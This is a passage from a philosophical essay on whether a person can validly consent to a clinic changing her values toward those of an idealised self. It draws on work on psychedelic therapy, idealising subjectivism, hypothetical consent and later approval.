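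There is also a more innocent explanation. Someone who thinks family is equally likely to become two points more or two points less important to them might reasonably predict no change, even though they expect to change by two points. Mara could make the same mistake about the whole programme. She has no reason to expect any one of her values to move in a particular direction, so she may predict that each will stay as it is and end up picturing someone very like herself.

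None of this defeats consent in ordinary life. People underestimate how much they will change, and their 25-year mortgages are still valid. But given this tendency, Mara's confidence that she will still be much the same person is weak evidence that she will be, and the clinic should not encourage that confidence.

### The dispute over psychedelic therapy

Doctors already face a version of Mara's case. Jacobs cites an early pooled analysis of psilocybin studies, in which 18 per cent of participants said their values had changed for the better and 5 per cent said they had changed for the worse. For relationships, the figures were 25 and 7 per cent. Another study involved long-term smokers who averaged 18 cigarettes a day and had already tried to quit seven times. Those who succeeded often said that giving up smoking was one of the least important effects of the treatment.

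Jacobs does not think these findings make the therapy unethical. Since nobody can obtain fully informed consent to a transformation, he argues, nobody can have a duty to obtain it. Doctors still need the patient's authorisation, and should warn patients that the problem they came with may eventually seem minor to them. He suggests a different term, such as "reflective commitment", so that neither doctor nor patient thinks the patient has weighed the outcomes in the usual way.

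The bioethicists Smith and Sisti are less worried, pointing out that people validly consent to marriage, new jobs and psychotherapy without being able to imagine them fully. Villiger replies that most of these changes are either easy to reverse or gradual enough that a person can stop along the way. People also know roughly what a new job is like. But a single psychedelic session can change someone permanently, and they may never have experienced anything remotely like it.

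Villiger's own defence of consent starts from how bad the patient's life is now. He borrows Rachel McKinnon's argument about gender transition. For many trans people, not transitioning means near-certain unhappiness, while transitioning might bring happiness. They do not need to know what life after transition is like to see that it can hardly be worse. Someone with severe depression can reason the same way if the treatment has a good record. Villiger cites a meta-analysis in which 57 per cent of patients responded to psychedelic therapy and 45 per cent went into remission. In two groups of 250 and 110 participants, 0.9 per cent had negative symptoms after their sessions. A review of 43 studies found no serious long-term harm directly due to the drugs.

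Villiger admits that these figures are preliminary and come from small, closely supervised trials that excluded people with psychotic or bipolar disorders. More importantly for Mara, the figures mostly measure symptoms. A patient who recovered from depression and also lost interest in his marriage would count as a success, and might call himself one. Counting the 5 per cent who thought their values had changed for the worse does not fully capture such cases either, because patients judged the change by the values they had afterwards.

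The defence would not help Mara in any case. Villiger contrasts his depressed patient with Paul's example of a saxophonist, blind from birth, who is considering surgery that would let him see. The saxophonist likes his life, and both his career and his way of understanding the world depend on touch and sound. Sight might improve his life or ruin what he has built, and he cannot tell which. Mara is in much the same position, since she loves her family, her faith and her music and is not trying to escape from anything. Villiger accepts that his argument often fails even for smokers, whose lives may not be bad enough to make almost any change worth the risk.

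### Abortion and the law

A similar dispute has arisen over abortion. In *Can unpredictability undermine consent?*, Sakr (2025) reports the philosopher Joona Räsänen's argument that abortion can change a woman's values, identity and outlook. Räsänen argues that she therefore cannot fully understand beforehand what it will mean to her, so her consent may be less secure than people assume.

Sakr, who teaches medical law, replies that the law has never required this kind of foresight. It requires doctors to disclose material clinical risks and reasonable alternatives, and patients to choose voluntarily. People donate organs and undergo high-risk surgery without knowing who they will be afterwards. He also argues that continuing a pregnancy is at least as unpredictable as ending one, yet nobody demands special consent procedures for giving birth. If unpredictability undermined consent to one,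 it would undermine consent to both, and the woman has to choose one of them.

Deciding case by case, according to whether a patient's values changed, leads to strange results. *Transformative Experiences*, an essay by Jennett, a student fellow at Santa Clara University, describes an 18-year-old who has an abortion so that she can continue her business degree. She is surprised by the strength of her grief and decides to go into women's health care instead. Jennett concludes that the woman could not have given informed consent as people usually understand it. A patient who has eyelid surgery and is simply pleased with the result raises no such difficulty. But a doctor has to know whether consent is valid before treating someone, and nobody knew beforehand which patient would change. Villiger avoids this by saying that a real chance of transformation is enough to create the problem. On that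 view, the problem arises for a very large number of medical decisions, which strengthens Sakr's case for a lower standard.

Sakr's argument is strong against anyone who would single out abortion, but it gives the clinic less support. Morality may sometimes require foresight even though the law does not, and the legal standard developed for treatments that don't aim to change the patient's values. When a surgeon removes a tumour, any such change is a side effect. In Mara's programme it is the purpose, so even a narrow duty to disclose material facts would seem to cover it. Jacobs notes that fertility treatment and gender-affirming surgery also aim at a transformation. Unlike Mara, however, those patients know what kind of change they are seeking.

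Sakr would rather give people better support than require knowledge they cannot have. Drawing on work by Neil Levy and Dominic Wilkinson, he recommends "scaffolded" consent, which includes unbiased information, counselling that does not steer the patient, and protection from coercion. The clinic could offer Mara all three. This support would make her decision more her own, although she would know no more about the result.

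### A right to decide on one's own transformation

Even if Mara cannot foresee her values well enough to choose rationally, two recent proposals give reasons why the clinic or her family should not choose for her. Farbod Akhlaghi argues for a right to "revelatory autonomy", the right to discover who one will become by choosing a transformative experience. He bases it on the value of making oneself through one's own choices. If he is right, other people are not entitled to stop Mara because she does not know the outcome, since finding out is part of what the right protects.

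Silver (2026), in *Don't Tell Me to Change*, adds a right to refuse. He imagines a strong student of 17 whose parents force him to start university a year early. Silver thinks this wrongs the boy even if he ends up happier, and even if he had no other plans. Silver also discusses a version of *The Terminator* in which a man from the future demands that Sarah Connor have the child who will save humanity. Perhaps she ought to agree, but Silver thinks the demand would still wrong her. People have partly made themselves who they are, and he argues that they are entitled to affirm the result by choosing not to change.

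This right does not depend on whether a person's present values are good. Mara may keep her values even if she gives strangers too little weight, and the clinic cannot override her refusal merely by showing that she would be better off. But Silver thinks criminals and bullies may forfeit this right, because the way they live violates other people's rights. He also considers the argument that people in rich countries forfeit it by benefiting from harm to the global poor. If that argument succeeds, Mara's neglect of strangers might leave her open to pressure to change, though Silver does not say that it does.

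Both rights give Mara the authority to accept or refuse the programme, but having them does not mean she understands it well enough for her acceptance to be informed. They may also protect her less after her values change. Silver holds that people have a claim to preserve their values only if they were autonomous when they formed them. Mara can therefore claim the same right against anyone who wants to change her back if she reasons her way to her new values, but it is doubtful that she can if the clinic simply installs them.

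## What an idealised self is, and why there may be more than one

A right to decide for herself does not give Mara a basis for deciding. The clinic thinks it can help because it is offering only new values that her idealised self would choose. Many philosophers hold that what is good for a person depends on what an idealised version of that person would want. If they are right, and the clinic can do what it promises, Mara may have good reason to accept her new values even though she cannot foresee them.

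The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, calls this view idealising subjectivism. He defines it as the view that something is valuable for a person if, and because, that person would value it after some idealisation procedure. The "because" is essential, since someone who believes in independent facts about value can also consult a well-informed self, as evidence of those facts. Idealising subjectivists think there are no such facts, and that the idealised self's attitudes make things good for the person.

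### Advisers and examples

People often want things only because they are wrong about them. In *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, Loeb (1995) describes a thirsty person who no longer wants to drink from a glass after learning that it holds poison, and someone who no longer wants to see a man hanged after learning that the man is the defence lawyer. In each case the later desire seems better, apparently because of the extra information. In a survey written with a co-author on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer crazy88 traces full-information theories back to Henry Sidgwick. In 1874 Sidgwick considered the idea that a person's good is what he would want now if he correctly foresaw the consequences of everything he could do.

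Richard Brandt turned the idea into a procedure. Velleman (1988) explains in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* that Brandt thought "good" should mean what a person would desire after "cognitive psychotherapy". In this therapy, she repeatedly and vividly pictures every fact that could affect her desires, drawing only on logic, the science of her day and evidence open to everyone. Brandt held that whatever she wants at the end is rational for her to want.

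But a fully informed person does not always want what an uninformed one needs. In crazy88's example, someone who wants to see a film has good reason to look up the showing times, but her fully informed counterpart already knows them and has no wish to. Peter Railton's 1986 version avoids this problem. He held that a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he looked at his present situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. The informed self then advises the uninformed person on what to want. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, calls this the advice model.

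In discussing reasons for action, Michael Smith drew the same contrast between taking an ideal self's advice and following its example. He imagines a squash player who has lost so badly that he wants to hit his opponent with his racket. If the player were calm and fully rational, he would walk over and shake hands. But because he isn't calm, he may lash out if he gets that close, so his ideal self would advise him to leave.

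The same distinction applies to Mara. An idealised Mara who knew every sonata by heart might have no further use for a piano, but still want the Mara of 40 to go on playing. To follow her example, Mara would sell the piano. To take her advice, she would practise. Mara can therefore accept Railton's theory and still turn the programme down, because the theory does not require her to become her own adviser. The adviser might even recommend against it, knowing what the change would cost her son. To get from the theory to the programme, the clinic needs a further claim: that a fully informed Mara would want the actual Mara to have the same values as her adviser. (It could also offer something more modest, by working out what the adviser would recommend and giving Mara those wants without the rest of the adviser's mind.)

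### Whether one adviser could know enough

An adviser who compares lives has to know what each one would be like, and Velleman, Loeb, David Sobel and Connie Rosati all doubted that anyone could. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) recalls his own example of an adviser comparing all the first kisses a person might have. The adviser would need to experience each kiss, but after the first one, none of the others would be a first kiss.

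In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) considers larger choices, such as between a religious life and a secular one, or between the arts and business. On each path, a person would become someone different and come to value some of what she found there. It is hard to see how one adviser could know at first hand both what prayer is like for a lifelong believer and what life is like for someone who has never thought of praying.

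A possible way round this, which crazy88 describes from a 1994 paper by Sobel, is for the adviser to live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and get all the memories back at the end. Sobel found two faults in this. Remembering a life of faith after a hundred other lives may be very unlike living it, so the adviser could misjudge even a life it had led. Getting all the memories back at once might also drive the adviser mad. We could stipulate that the adviser stays sane, but perhaps anyone similar enough to Mara to speak for her would go mad, in which case no suitable adviser exists.

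Sobel also worried that an adviser might be too used to perfection. It might see Mara's life the way Mara would see life after a severe brain injury, and conclude that she would be better off dead, even if her life was going well. A milder bias would matter too, because an adviser who looked down on all ordinary pleasures would undervalue her music, however good music is for people like her.

Another problem is that a person may have more than one idealised adviser. Fully informed versions of Mara at 40 and at 60 would start from different concerns and might disagree, and it seems arbitrary to listen to only one. crazy88 and the co-author suggest a parliament in which versions of a person from different ages, developed along different paths, vote and trade with one another. No member has to live every life, so nobody's memory needs erasing. But both writers admit that no member could compare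 all the lives either, and that choosing members carelessly might fill the parliament with insane versions of the person.

The voting rules can also decide the result. Suppose three idealised Maras rank what she should care about most.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | Music | Strangers | Mathematics |
| Version B | Strangers | Mathematics | Music |
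| Version C | Mathematics | Music | Strangers |

By two votes to one, music beats strangers, strangers beat mathematics, and mathematics beats music. The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern in the eighteenth century. If the parliament votes on two of the options and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of voting chooses what Mara will care about most.

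Even an adviser who knew everything might lack authority over Mara. According to Norlin's (1995) review of Rosati's paper, Rosati starts from the premise that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. Full information might change someone's motivations so much that this connection breaks. Rosati also objects that full-information theories identify a person with her present motivations, although her ideals may conflict with them. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are themselves part of what motivates her. Mara's wish to be free of envy would then help to determine which adviser speaks for her. This works if her ideals are clear, but it helps less with her faith if part of her wants to believe more firmly and part wants to look at the evidence again.

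Sobel, who defends informed-desire theories despite his earlier objections, thinks that something a person does not yet want need not be alien to her. A parent who says "try it, you might like it" is appealing to what happens to please the child. Butter pecan ice cream suits someone who would enjoy it, even if she has never wanted any. But she would enjoy it because of tastes she already has, whereas Mara's adviser may have acquired new ones.

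### Why idealise at all

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch raised a more basic problem, which Sobel summarises and then answers. Someone who wants to know the time should make sure her watch has a good battery, because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever her watch showed, checking the battery would be pointless. Enoch thinks the same is true of idealising desires for people who deny that there are values independent of our desires. On their view, there is no right answer for informed desires to track, so they have no reason to prefer informed desires to the ones people actually have.

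Enoch considers other justifications for idealising. Informed desires match common judgements about what is good for people better than actual desires do, but he thinks it is ad hoc to adopt a theory just because it gives the answers one wanted. David Lewis pointed out that people try to imagine their options more fully before they trust their desires. Enoch replies that they do this because they believe, perhaps wrongly, that there is an independent fact to discover. He is more sympathetic to theorists who admit that they are revising ordinary ideas about value instead of describing them.

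Sobel answers that information improves the desire itself. Someone comparing ice creams might clean her palate between flavours and vary the order she tastes them in. She does this to find out what each flavour is really like, and need not believe that one is best whatever she thinks of it. Sobel argues that a desire formed on a false picture of something is, in a sense, not really for that thing. A subjectivist therefore has a reason of her own to give informed desires more authority.

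This is a good answer when a person is ignorant about her options, but it justifies little beyond an accurate forecast. It would not justify the clinic in making Mara more empathetic or more consistent. Sobel also accepts that idealisation loses this justification to the extent that it cannot provide a perfect forecast, and he and the other critics had doubted that it could. Enoch rejected Sobel's defence in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

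### Galaxy Joe and the novel

Carlsmith has doubts about idealising subjectivism, although he had taken it as his best guess. He compares people with an imaginary robot, Clippy, whose programmers have written "maximise paperclips" into one part of its design. They could make Clippy far more knowledgeable without changing that instruction, and its goal would stay the same. Carlsmith assumes that people have no such separate part, and that their beliefs, values and habits of thought are tangled together. The idealising procedure has to turn this tangle into a coherent set of values. If he is right, the clinic cannot promise to improve Mara's knowledge and reasoning while leaving her real values alone, because her real values are whatever the procedure produces.

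Carlsmith also thinks a fully informed self would be much stranger than most philosophers assume. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, called galaxy Joe. Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of light bouncing in complicated patterns between tiny mirrored machines that compute something the original Joe has no concept of. Galaxy Joe admits he cannot explain why this is good. He says it is a bit like happiness, compares it to abstract jazz, and thinks it is probably not conscious. Joe could create a world of happy puppies instead, but galaxy Joe tells him this would be a terrible mistake.

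By hypothesis, Joe would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the same procedure. But he cannot tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious that he has missed or has just turned into a stranger with odd tastes. Galaxy Joe's confidence does not help, because he would be equally confident either way. Mara would have the same difficulty if her idealised self recommended values she could not understand.

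In Carlsmith's next example, which involves no cognitive enhancement, a certain novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or direct errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. If his idealised self has read everything, it has read the novel and is an egoist. If the idealisation procedure leaves the novel out, someone has decided that the book corrupts readers instead of enlightening them. The altruist agrees with that judgement now, but he would reject it after reading the novel.

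One possible test treats a method of persuasion as suspect if it would work equally well for any message. A pattern of pixels that could convince people of anything would be suspect, but so would much of ordinary life, since people grow attached to whichever family and home town they happen to have. Mara would have loved a different son just as much, and nobody would call that brainwashing. The test also misses the novel, which may convert people because of its content.

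### Three ways to choose a procedure

Carlsmith considers three ways of deciding which procedures have authority: without reference to the person's attitudes, by her actual attitudes, or by her idealised ones. He finds problems with all three.

Full information seems to him the best candidate for a procedure that anyone could justify without consulting the person. It would correct mistakes such as that of Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy but does not know that it is a robot with no feelings. This case is easy because Alfred only learns how to get what he already wanted. Giovanni's case is harder. He thinks it would be wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, but permissible to buy the suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child. He also thinks there is no morally relevant difference between the two choices. He has to give up one of these beliefs, and more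 facts about suits and children may not help him decide which.

Someone who balances moral principles against intuitions has to decide how much weight to give simplicity. Simplicity may be a good guide in physics if physical truths are often simple, but that is no reason to prefer simple values if there is no independent truth about value. For similar reasons, Carlsmith doubts that the facts alone can show how to run a parliament of selves, or why people should be calm when they decide what they value.

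The order of experiences may also matter. In ordinary life, people's values depend on accidents such as whom they meet and what they read. If Mara read the egoist novel and then spent a year nursing the dying, she might end up with different values than if she had nursed first. Ten such experiences can come in 3,628,800 orders, and requiring her to have all ten would not determine the order in which she has them.

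Carlsmith also wonders why a being so unlike the original person should speak for them. Someone deciding whether to put down a dog would be unlikely to consult a godlike intelligence that had once been the dog, and it is not obvious why humans should be different.

The clinic could instead choose a procedure based on Mara's actual attitudes. Perhaps she trusts long conversations, distrusts drugs and wants to decide calmly. The procedure would then at least be one she had chosen. But her views about procedures may conflict, just as her other values do. Telling her to resolve the conflict by the best procedure would be like telling a committee that cannot agree on a voting rule to vote using the best one. Her answers about which procedure she prefers might also depend on irrelevant things, such as the weather or what she had eaten.

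It is also unclear why her preferences about procedures should outrank her other preferences. Carlsmith describes Harriet, who has a sadistic desire for a colleague to suffer and wishes she did not have it. He points out that both are just desires, and asks why the wish, which most people would side with, should take priority because it is about the other desire.

If a person's actual attitudes determine which procedure is right for them, they also cannot be mistaken about the procedure. But if Mara learned that her favourite method of reflection would end her love for her son, she might reasonably conclude that the method was flawed. Another person might choose a procedure that fixed his opinions permanently while he was still badly misinformed. His friends would think he had chosen badly, and would probably say that he would choose differently if he knew more.

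The friends' appeal to his idealised attitudes is circular, because they first have to say how to idealise him. They could look for procedures that he would approve of after going through them, but brainwashing might pass that test. They could also add more checks, for example by defining his true values as whatever ten copies of him would settle on after a thousand years, with another ten copies checking every step. But one could always ask for a hundred copies, or another layer of checking. Carlsmith compares this to a game in which people try to name the largest number.

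### Convergence, tolerance and choice

None of this would matter much if every reasonable procedure led to roughly the same values. Carlsmith thinks this is possible. Perhaps the order in which Mara reads things makes no lasting difference, and all the versions of her who really understood would agree. Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition also relies on wishes converging. But convergence is only a hope, and how people's values form in ordinary life gives some reason to doubt it.

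Perhaps a person's idealised selves don't need to agree completely. They might disagree about a great deal and still all reject some things, just as some people are bald even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs it takes not to be. Carlsmith thinks it would be a real mistake for him to devote his resources to eating bricks or torturing cats, because none of his remotely plausible idealised selves would want to. He also suggests that the world any of them would create might be better, from his own perspective, than the one he would create without further reflection.

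This reply is useful to Mara because the clinic could commit to changing only values on which a wide range of procedures agree. If nearly every idealised Mara gave more weight to strangers but they disagreed about music, the clinic would make the first change and leave her attitude to music as it is. Someone would still have to decide which procedures to include, and agreement among badly chosen ones would mean little.

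crazy88 and the co-author give another reason for tolerance. They say that a definition of a person's good has to give a plausible answer in every case, but a method of finding out what is good for someone only has to be accurate enough to be useful. They would consider themselves better informed about their own values if they knew what their parliament had decided. This is a reasonable standard for advice, since Mara can reject advice that seems wrong. It is less reasonable for a programme that replaces the values she would use to notice a mistake.

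Carlsmith thinks that people have to do more than look for the right procedure. Suppose someone believes she should do whatever she would do with full information, and then gets full information. Under her rule, she should now do whatever she would do, which is what she was trying to decide. In a short summary of the essay, Carlsmith writes that people cannot forever try to approximate the selves they would become, and have to create themselves actively. He takes the contrast between passive and active ethics from Ruth Chang and describes his own position as closer to existentialism. A friend of Carlsmith's worried that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith replies that the friend could simply reject that self, even if every procedure led to it.

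He still thinks that idealised selves can be good advisers. He sometimes imagines a ghost of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time and see other people's lives clearly, but is not much cleverer than he is. If the ghost told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen. He trusts it partly because it is so ordinary, and trusts it less as he imagines it becoming stranger.

Carlsmith admits that he has no worked-out account of how a choice can avoid being arbitrary if it does not try to meet any standard. His view would also leave Mara exposed to her present mistakes, because she would have to choose at 40 which idealised selves to trust, when she may give too little weight to strangers. He could reply that nobody else can make the choice for her, but this does not make her more likely to choose well.

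### Who fills in the cheque

If several equally defensible ways of idealising Mara lead to different values, "whatever my idealised self would choose" does not pick out a single outcome. When she agrees to it, she may think she is agreeing to one particular set of values that nobody has discovered yet. But it is like agreeing to accept a fair jury's verdict when different fair juries would reach different verdicts. Whoever selects the jury has some influence over the verdict, and whoever selects the idealising procedure has some influence over the values Mara has agreed to.

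The clinic therefore partly determines Mara's future values when it specifies the procedure. It has to decide how long she will reflect, what she will read first, which of her feelings count as biases, and how to settle disagreements between her possible selves. These choices affect the result even if the clinic makes them honestly. Two equally careful clinics could start with the same Mara and produce people with very different values, each convinced that the other's clinic had made a mistake.

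However, the clinic can disclose these decisions before Mara agrees, even though it cannot tell her what her final values will be. It can explain why it chose its procedure and tell her that other reasonable procedures might lead to different values. If it only says that it will "find out what she really values", it hides that it has made a choice, and by Manson and O'Neill's standard Mara might not have consented to the clinic making it for her.

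Mara could also specify the procedure herself. The clinic would then have less influence over the result, but she would have to rely on her values at 40 to decide which methods to trust.

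## Whether the changed self's approval counts as consent

Even if nobody could fault its procedure, the clinic would need permission to use it on Mara. If she hesitates, the clinic might argue that her idealised self would agree, or that she will be glad afterwards. In either case Mara has not consented, so the clinic has to show that something else can substitute for her consent.

### Consent that nobody gave

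Doctors often treat an unconscious patient on the ground that she would have agreed if awake. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, compares this with a case he loosely adapts from Mill. A walker is about to cross a bridge he does not know is unsafe. A bystander who does not speak his language cannot warn him in time, so he holds the walker back by force. The walker does not consent to this, but he would have agreed, or changed his plans, if he had known about the bridge.

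There are two main reasons to doubt that hypothetical consent matters. One is that consent is a power, and a power has no effect until someone uses it, so consent that someone only would have given changes nothing. The other is that hypothetical consent seems redundant. An unconscious patient who needs a blood transfusion would have agreed to it because she wants to live and has people she loves, and those facts seem to justify the transfusion by themselves.

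Enoch replies to the charge of redundancy that the patient could have agreed for many different reasons, such as fear of death, a habit of obeying doctors, or a wish to finish a philosophy paper. If the transfusion is permissible in every case, what matters is that she would have agreed, whatever her reason. He thinks this reply suits conditions such as "if she had been awake" or "if he had known about the bridge". It may not suit "if he had been rational", because asking what a rational person would agree to is already close to asking what there is good reason to agree to. The clinic's condition is more like this last one. Its claim that an idealised Mara would agree may only mean that the programme is good for her, which the clinic would have to argue for directly.

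To answer the other doubt, Enoch asks why actual consent matters. He imagines two unconscious patients who need a life-saving transfusion and would both refuse it if awake. One is terrified of needles and wishes he were not. The other is a Christian Scientist who objects on religious grounds and sees her faith as part of who she is. Enoch thinks the doctor may treat the anxious man, but that treating the believer is at least more troubling. He explains the difference by the depth of her commitment, since she endorses her wish to refuse, whereas the man would like to be rid of his. What they would have said if awake cannot explain the difference, because both would have said no. How they would feel later cannot explain it either, because Enoch thinks the difference would remain even if the believer turned out to be perfectly happy with the transfusion.

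Enoch calls this concern nonalienation, which means letting people live by the commitments they identify with. He thinks hypothetical consent can sometimes satisfy it. If Mara were unconscious and the clinic could never ask her, it would have a reasonable case for removing her envy of better musicians, which she already wishes she did not feel, but a much weaker case for removing her faith.

An idealised self's agreement is also hard to rely on because idealisation may remove the commitments that the clinic is supposed to respect. Enoch reports a suggestion from Sarah Moss about an unconscious Christian Scientist who would have lost his faith if he had been awake. Enoch is unsure whether this would make a transfusion any less of an assault on him. He suggests that waking might only hide a commitment the man really has, much as a fragile glass is still fragile when packed in foam. Similarly,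 if an idealised Mara without religion agrees to the programme, her agreement does not show that the programme respects the actual Mara's faith, because it shows only what someone without that faith would accept.

### An actual refusal

But Mara is awake and may say no. Enoch imagines that his daughter, worried about his health, refuses to pass him the salt. None of his deep commitments depends on salt, but it is his dinner, and if he insists, the decision is his. He calls this concern sovereignty and thinks hypothetical consent cannot satisfy it at all. Once he has made a decision that is his to make, what he would have decided under other conditions is irrelevant. By the same reasoning, a dictatorship would violate people's sovereignty even if it suited everyone's deepest commitments.

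Enoch leaves open whether a doctor may override the anxious man's refusal and give him the transfusion while he is awake. If the doctor may, the reason would be that saving the man's life outweighs his refusal, and the man would still not have consented.

The bridge is no exception, even though the bystander uses force on someone who is awake and wants to cross. The walker has only decided to cross a bridge he thinks is safe. When an interpreter arrives, he can hear the facts and decide again, so the force postpones his decision without replacing it. Mara's refusal could rest on the same sort of mistake. If she refuses because she wrongly thinks the programme would make her deaf, the clinic can correct her. If she refuses because she wants to keep her faith, there may be no fact that would change her mind. To get her agreement, the clinic would then have to change her values, and the Mara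 who refused would never get to decide again.

Mara's idealised self might even agree with her. Enoch concludes that an ideal adviser to someone who has actually refused sex would want the refusal respected. He also cites a case from Japa Pallikkathayil, in which a colleague would gladly lend you a book if you asked but would resent your taking it without asking. An idealised Mara might likewise welcome her new values and still think the clinic had no right to impose them.

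### "I'll be glad I did it"

The clinic's other argument is that Mara will be glad afterwards. People often reason this way. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes an evening when she could work on her paper or go to a film. She concluded that she should work because she would be glad the next day that she had, which seems sensible.

But the same reasoning leads to doubtful conclusions elsewhere. In one of Harman's cases, parents must decide whether to give their deaf baby a cochlear implant. They know that if they refuse, he will probably grow up to be a happy deaf adult, with friendships and interests shaped by his deafness. They will love him as he is and will not wish he had become someone very different, so they decide against the implant. In another case, a fourteen-year-old girl knows that if she has a baby now, she will love the child and be glad she did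 not wait. Most people would still advise her to wait.

The flaw in relying on later approval is sometimes easy to see. Harman imagines a drug that would lead her to make terrible choices and be delighted with them. That delight would be unreasonable, so it is not a good reason to take the drug. She also imagines being glad she went on an expedition because misleading evidence had convinced her that she had made an important discovery. The parents' gladness, by contrast, would be reasonable and based on an accurate understanding of their son's life.

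Something must still be wrong with the argument, because it also works in reverse. If the parents chose the implant, they would come to love a hearing son and be glad of that choice too. The argument would justify both refusing the implant and accepting it. Mara faces the same problem. If she refuses the programme, she may thank God at 60 that she kept her faith, and if she accepts, she may be relieved to have lost it. Even if both predictions are accurate, they cannot settle which she should do.

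Harman suggests that people who reason like this may be relying on a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. According to this principle, a person should have a preference now if she reasonably believes that she will have it later, that it will be reasonable, and that she will be no worse placed then to judge facts and values.

The parents' case gives a reason to doubt this. Their later preference is reasonable largely because of their attachment to the particular person their son has become. They do not have that attachment when they choose, so a preference that is reasonable later can be wrong for them now. Harman's example of finishing a paper is different because she already wants to finish it, and imagining the next day only reminds her of this. Mara is more like the man in another of Harman's cases who is considering joining the Army Reserves. He does not mind being lazy and likes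 challenging authority, but he knows that the army would teach him to value toughness and obedience. Harman rejects the argument that he should join because he would later be glad he had, though she says it may seem like good reasoning.

### Counting only what the future holds

The clinic could stop talking about approval and say instead that Mara's life will go better. In *Well-Being, the Self, and Radical Change*, Hawkins (2019) defends what she calls the future-based reasons view, which would support this claim. On this view, what a person has most self-interested reason to choose depends on how much good and bad each possible future contains for her. Neither her present desires nor the desires she would have if fully informed make a future good for her.

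Hawkins's example is Sharon, a painter with recurrent depression who believes her illness comes with her talent. A medicine would end the depression but also change her personality, and she would give up painting for other work. She does not want this. But on the medicine she would be happier, get more done and keep the loving relationships that depression now ruins. Hawkins thinks it would be good for Sharon to take it, and most readers will probably agree.

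Many philosophers who base reasons on desires would object to leaving out Sharon's current desires. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, reports that some of them treat only current desires as basic sources of reasons. Derek Parfit criticized such theories for being unable to explain why future reasons seem to matter now. For example, a 30-year-old man who doesn't care about his old age still seems to have some reason to save for it. Shemmer thinks Parfit was partly right, because future reasons sometimes have authority over what a person should decide today.

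However, the future-based view seems to justify too much. Hawkins also describes Chloe, whose life is going fairly well when a scientist offers her "the magnificent alteration". It would erase her memories and values and give her the personality most likely to lead to a good life. Former patients are doing wonderfully. On this view, Chloe should accept if the scientist is right about her prospects, but Hawkins and most other people find that very hard to believe.

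Hawkins tentatively answers that starting again involves a substantial loss of welfare. Suppose Mara has 40 years left, each worth 6 units of welfare if she refuses the programme, for a total of 240. If she accepts, she spends five years at −2 a year while she looks for new friends and new work, then 35 years at 7. The total is 235, so she should refuse even though 35 of the 40 years would be better. If those 35 years were worth 8 each, the total would be 270 and she should accept. If she had only 15 years left, accepting would give her 70 even at 8 a year after the first five, compared with 90 for refusing.

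These drawbacks explain why Sharon has more to gain than Chloe, since Sharon is young and her depression is already damaging her relationships. But how serious the drawbacks are depends on what makes a life good. Hawkins points out that if pleasure were all that mattered, a changed person could skip the slow work of building friendships and look for easier pleasures. Radical change would then be worthwhile much more often.

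The future-based view is a theory of what is good for a person. Even if it is correct, the clinic still needs the person's permission. Sharon's doctor may be right that the medicine would improve her life, but he still may not put it in her tea without her consent.

### Approval that the process produced

Mara's later approval might still be evidence that the clinic had done well. But unlike the friend who orders in the restaurant, the clinic would have changed the tastes she uses to judge its work.

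Carlsmith noted that even brainwashing can produce such approval. Someone who comes out of it caring about paperclips above all will approve of whatever made her care about them. Approval is evidence of a good process only if it is more likely after a good process than after a bad one. If 95 per cent of people would approve afterwards whether the programme was sound or corrupt, Mara's approval is no evidence of which kind she went through.

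Clients' disapproval after the programme would be more informative than their approval. The programme shapes the values they judge it by, so if they still wished they had never entered it, that would be a serious warning. The clinic should therefore publish its failures, but a lack of failures would be only weak evidence in the programme's favour.

The law sometimes lets later approval make up for missing consent. If an agent buys a painting for a client without authority, the client can ratify the purchase, and the law will generally treat it as if she had authorised it from the start. But the purchase did not change the client's taste in art, and she could have refused to pay. Mara's ratification would be less independent, because the change would have shaped the values she used to judge it. Her ratification might still affect what happens next. For instance, she could give up her own complaint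 against the clinic or refuse treatment to restore her old values.

### Preferences formed under pressure

A person's preferences may also have been shaped in troubling ways before she ever goes to a clinic. In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Richard Pettigrew considers someone who offers a visitor an ornament from her shelf. She is extremely altruistic, but only because her family punished her whenever she wanted anything for herself. The preference is really hers, and she endorses it on reflection. Pettigrew still thinks accepting the ornament would be somewhat wrong, though less wrong than if the visitor had threatened her. His other example is a patient who agrees to very risky surgery because everything in his society, from films to school lessons, has taught him that only a productive life has value.

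Other people influence nearly all of our preferences, so influence alone cannot be enough to spoil consent. Unjust pressure does not always spoil it either. Pettigrew imagines Holt, who never wanted children but has one because society and a partner make it so hard to refuse. While looking after the child, Holt comes to see games that once looked dull as a way of forming a bond, and discipline as a way of helping the child find out who they are. Pettigrew thinks that if Holt later agrees to have a second child, Holt's consent is fully effective.

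He attributes the difference to how the preferences formed. Holt paid close attention to raising a child and came to see it differently, but was free to reach another conclusion. The woman with the ornament had little such freedom, because wanting things for herself was dangerous. The patient may have had that freedom but lacked other ways of thinking about what makes a life worthwhile.

Holt's consent to a second child does not make the first decision free. Similarly, if Mara's new values formed in the right way, they could support her consent to further changes but could not supply the consent missing at the start. Pettigrew's account is also difficult to apply, because close attention can be hard to distinguish from making the best of things. With a child at home who needed them, Holt could not easily have gone on thinking that raising a child was dull. A convert who studies a sect's scriptures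 all day is also paying close attention to them. Whether she was free to reach a different conclusion depends on whether she could leave and who else she could talk to.

Mara's present values may have a similar history. Suppose her church taught her as a girl that caring about strangers would distract her from caring for her family. This might be a reason to doubt the values behind her refusal, but it would not give the clinic permission to replace them.

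### When to defer to a later self

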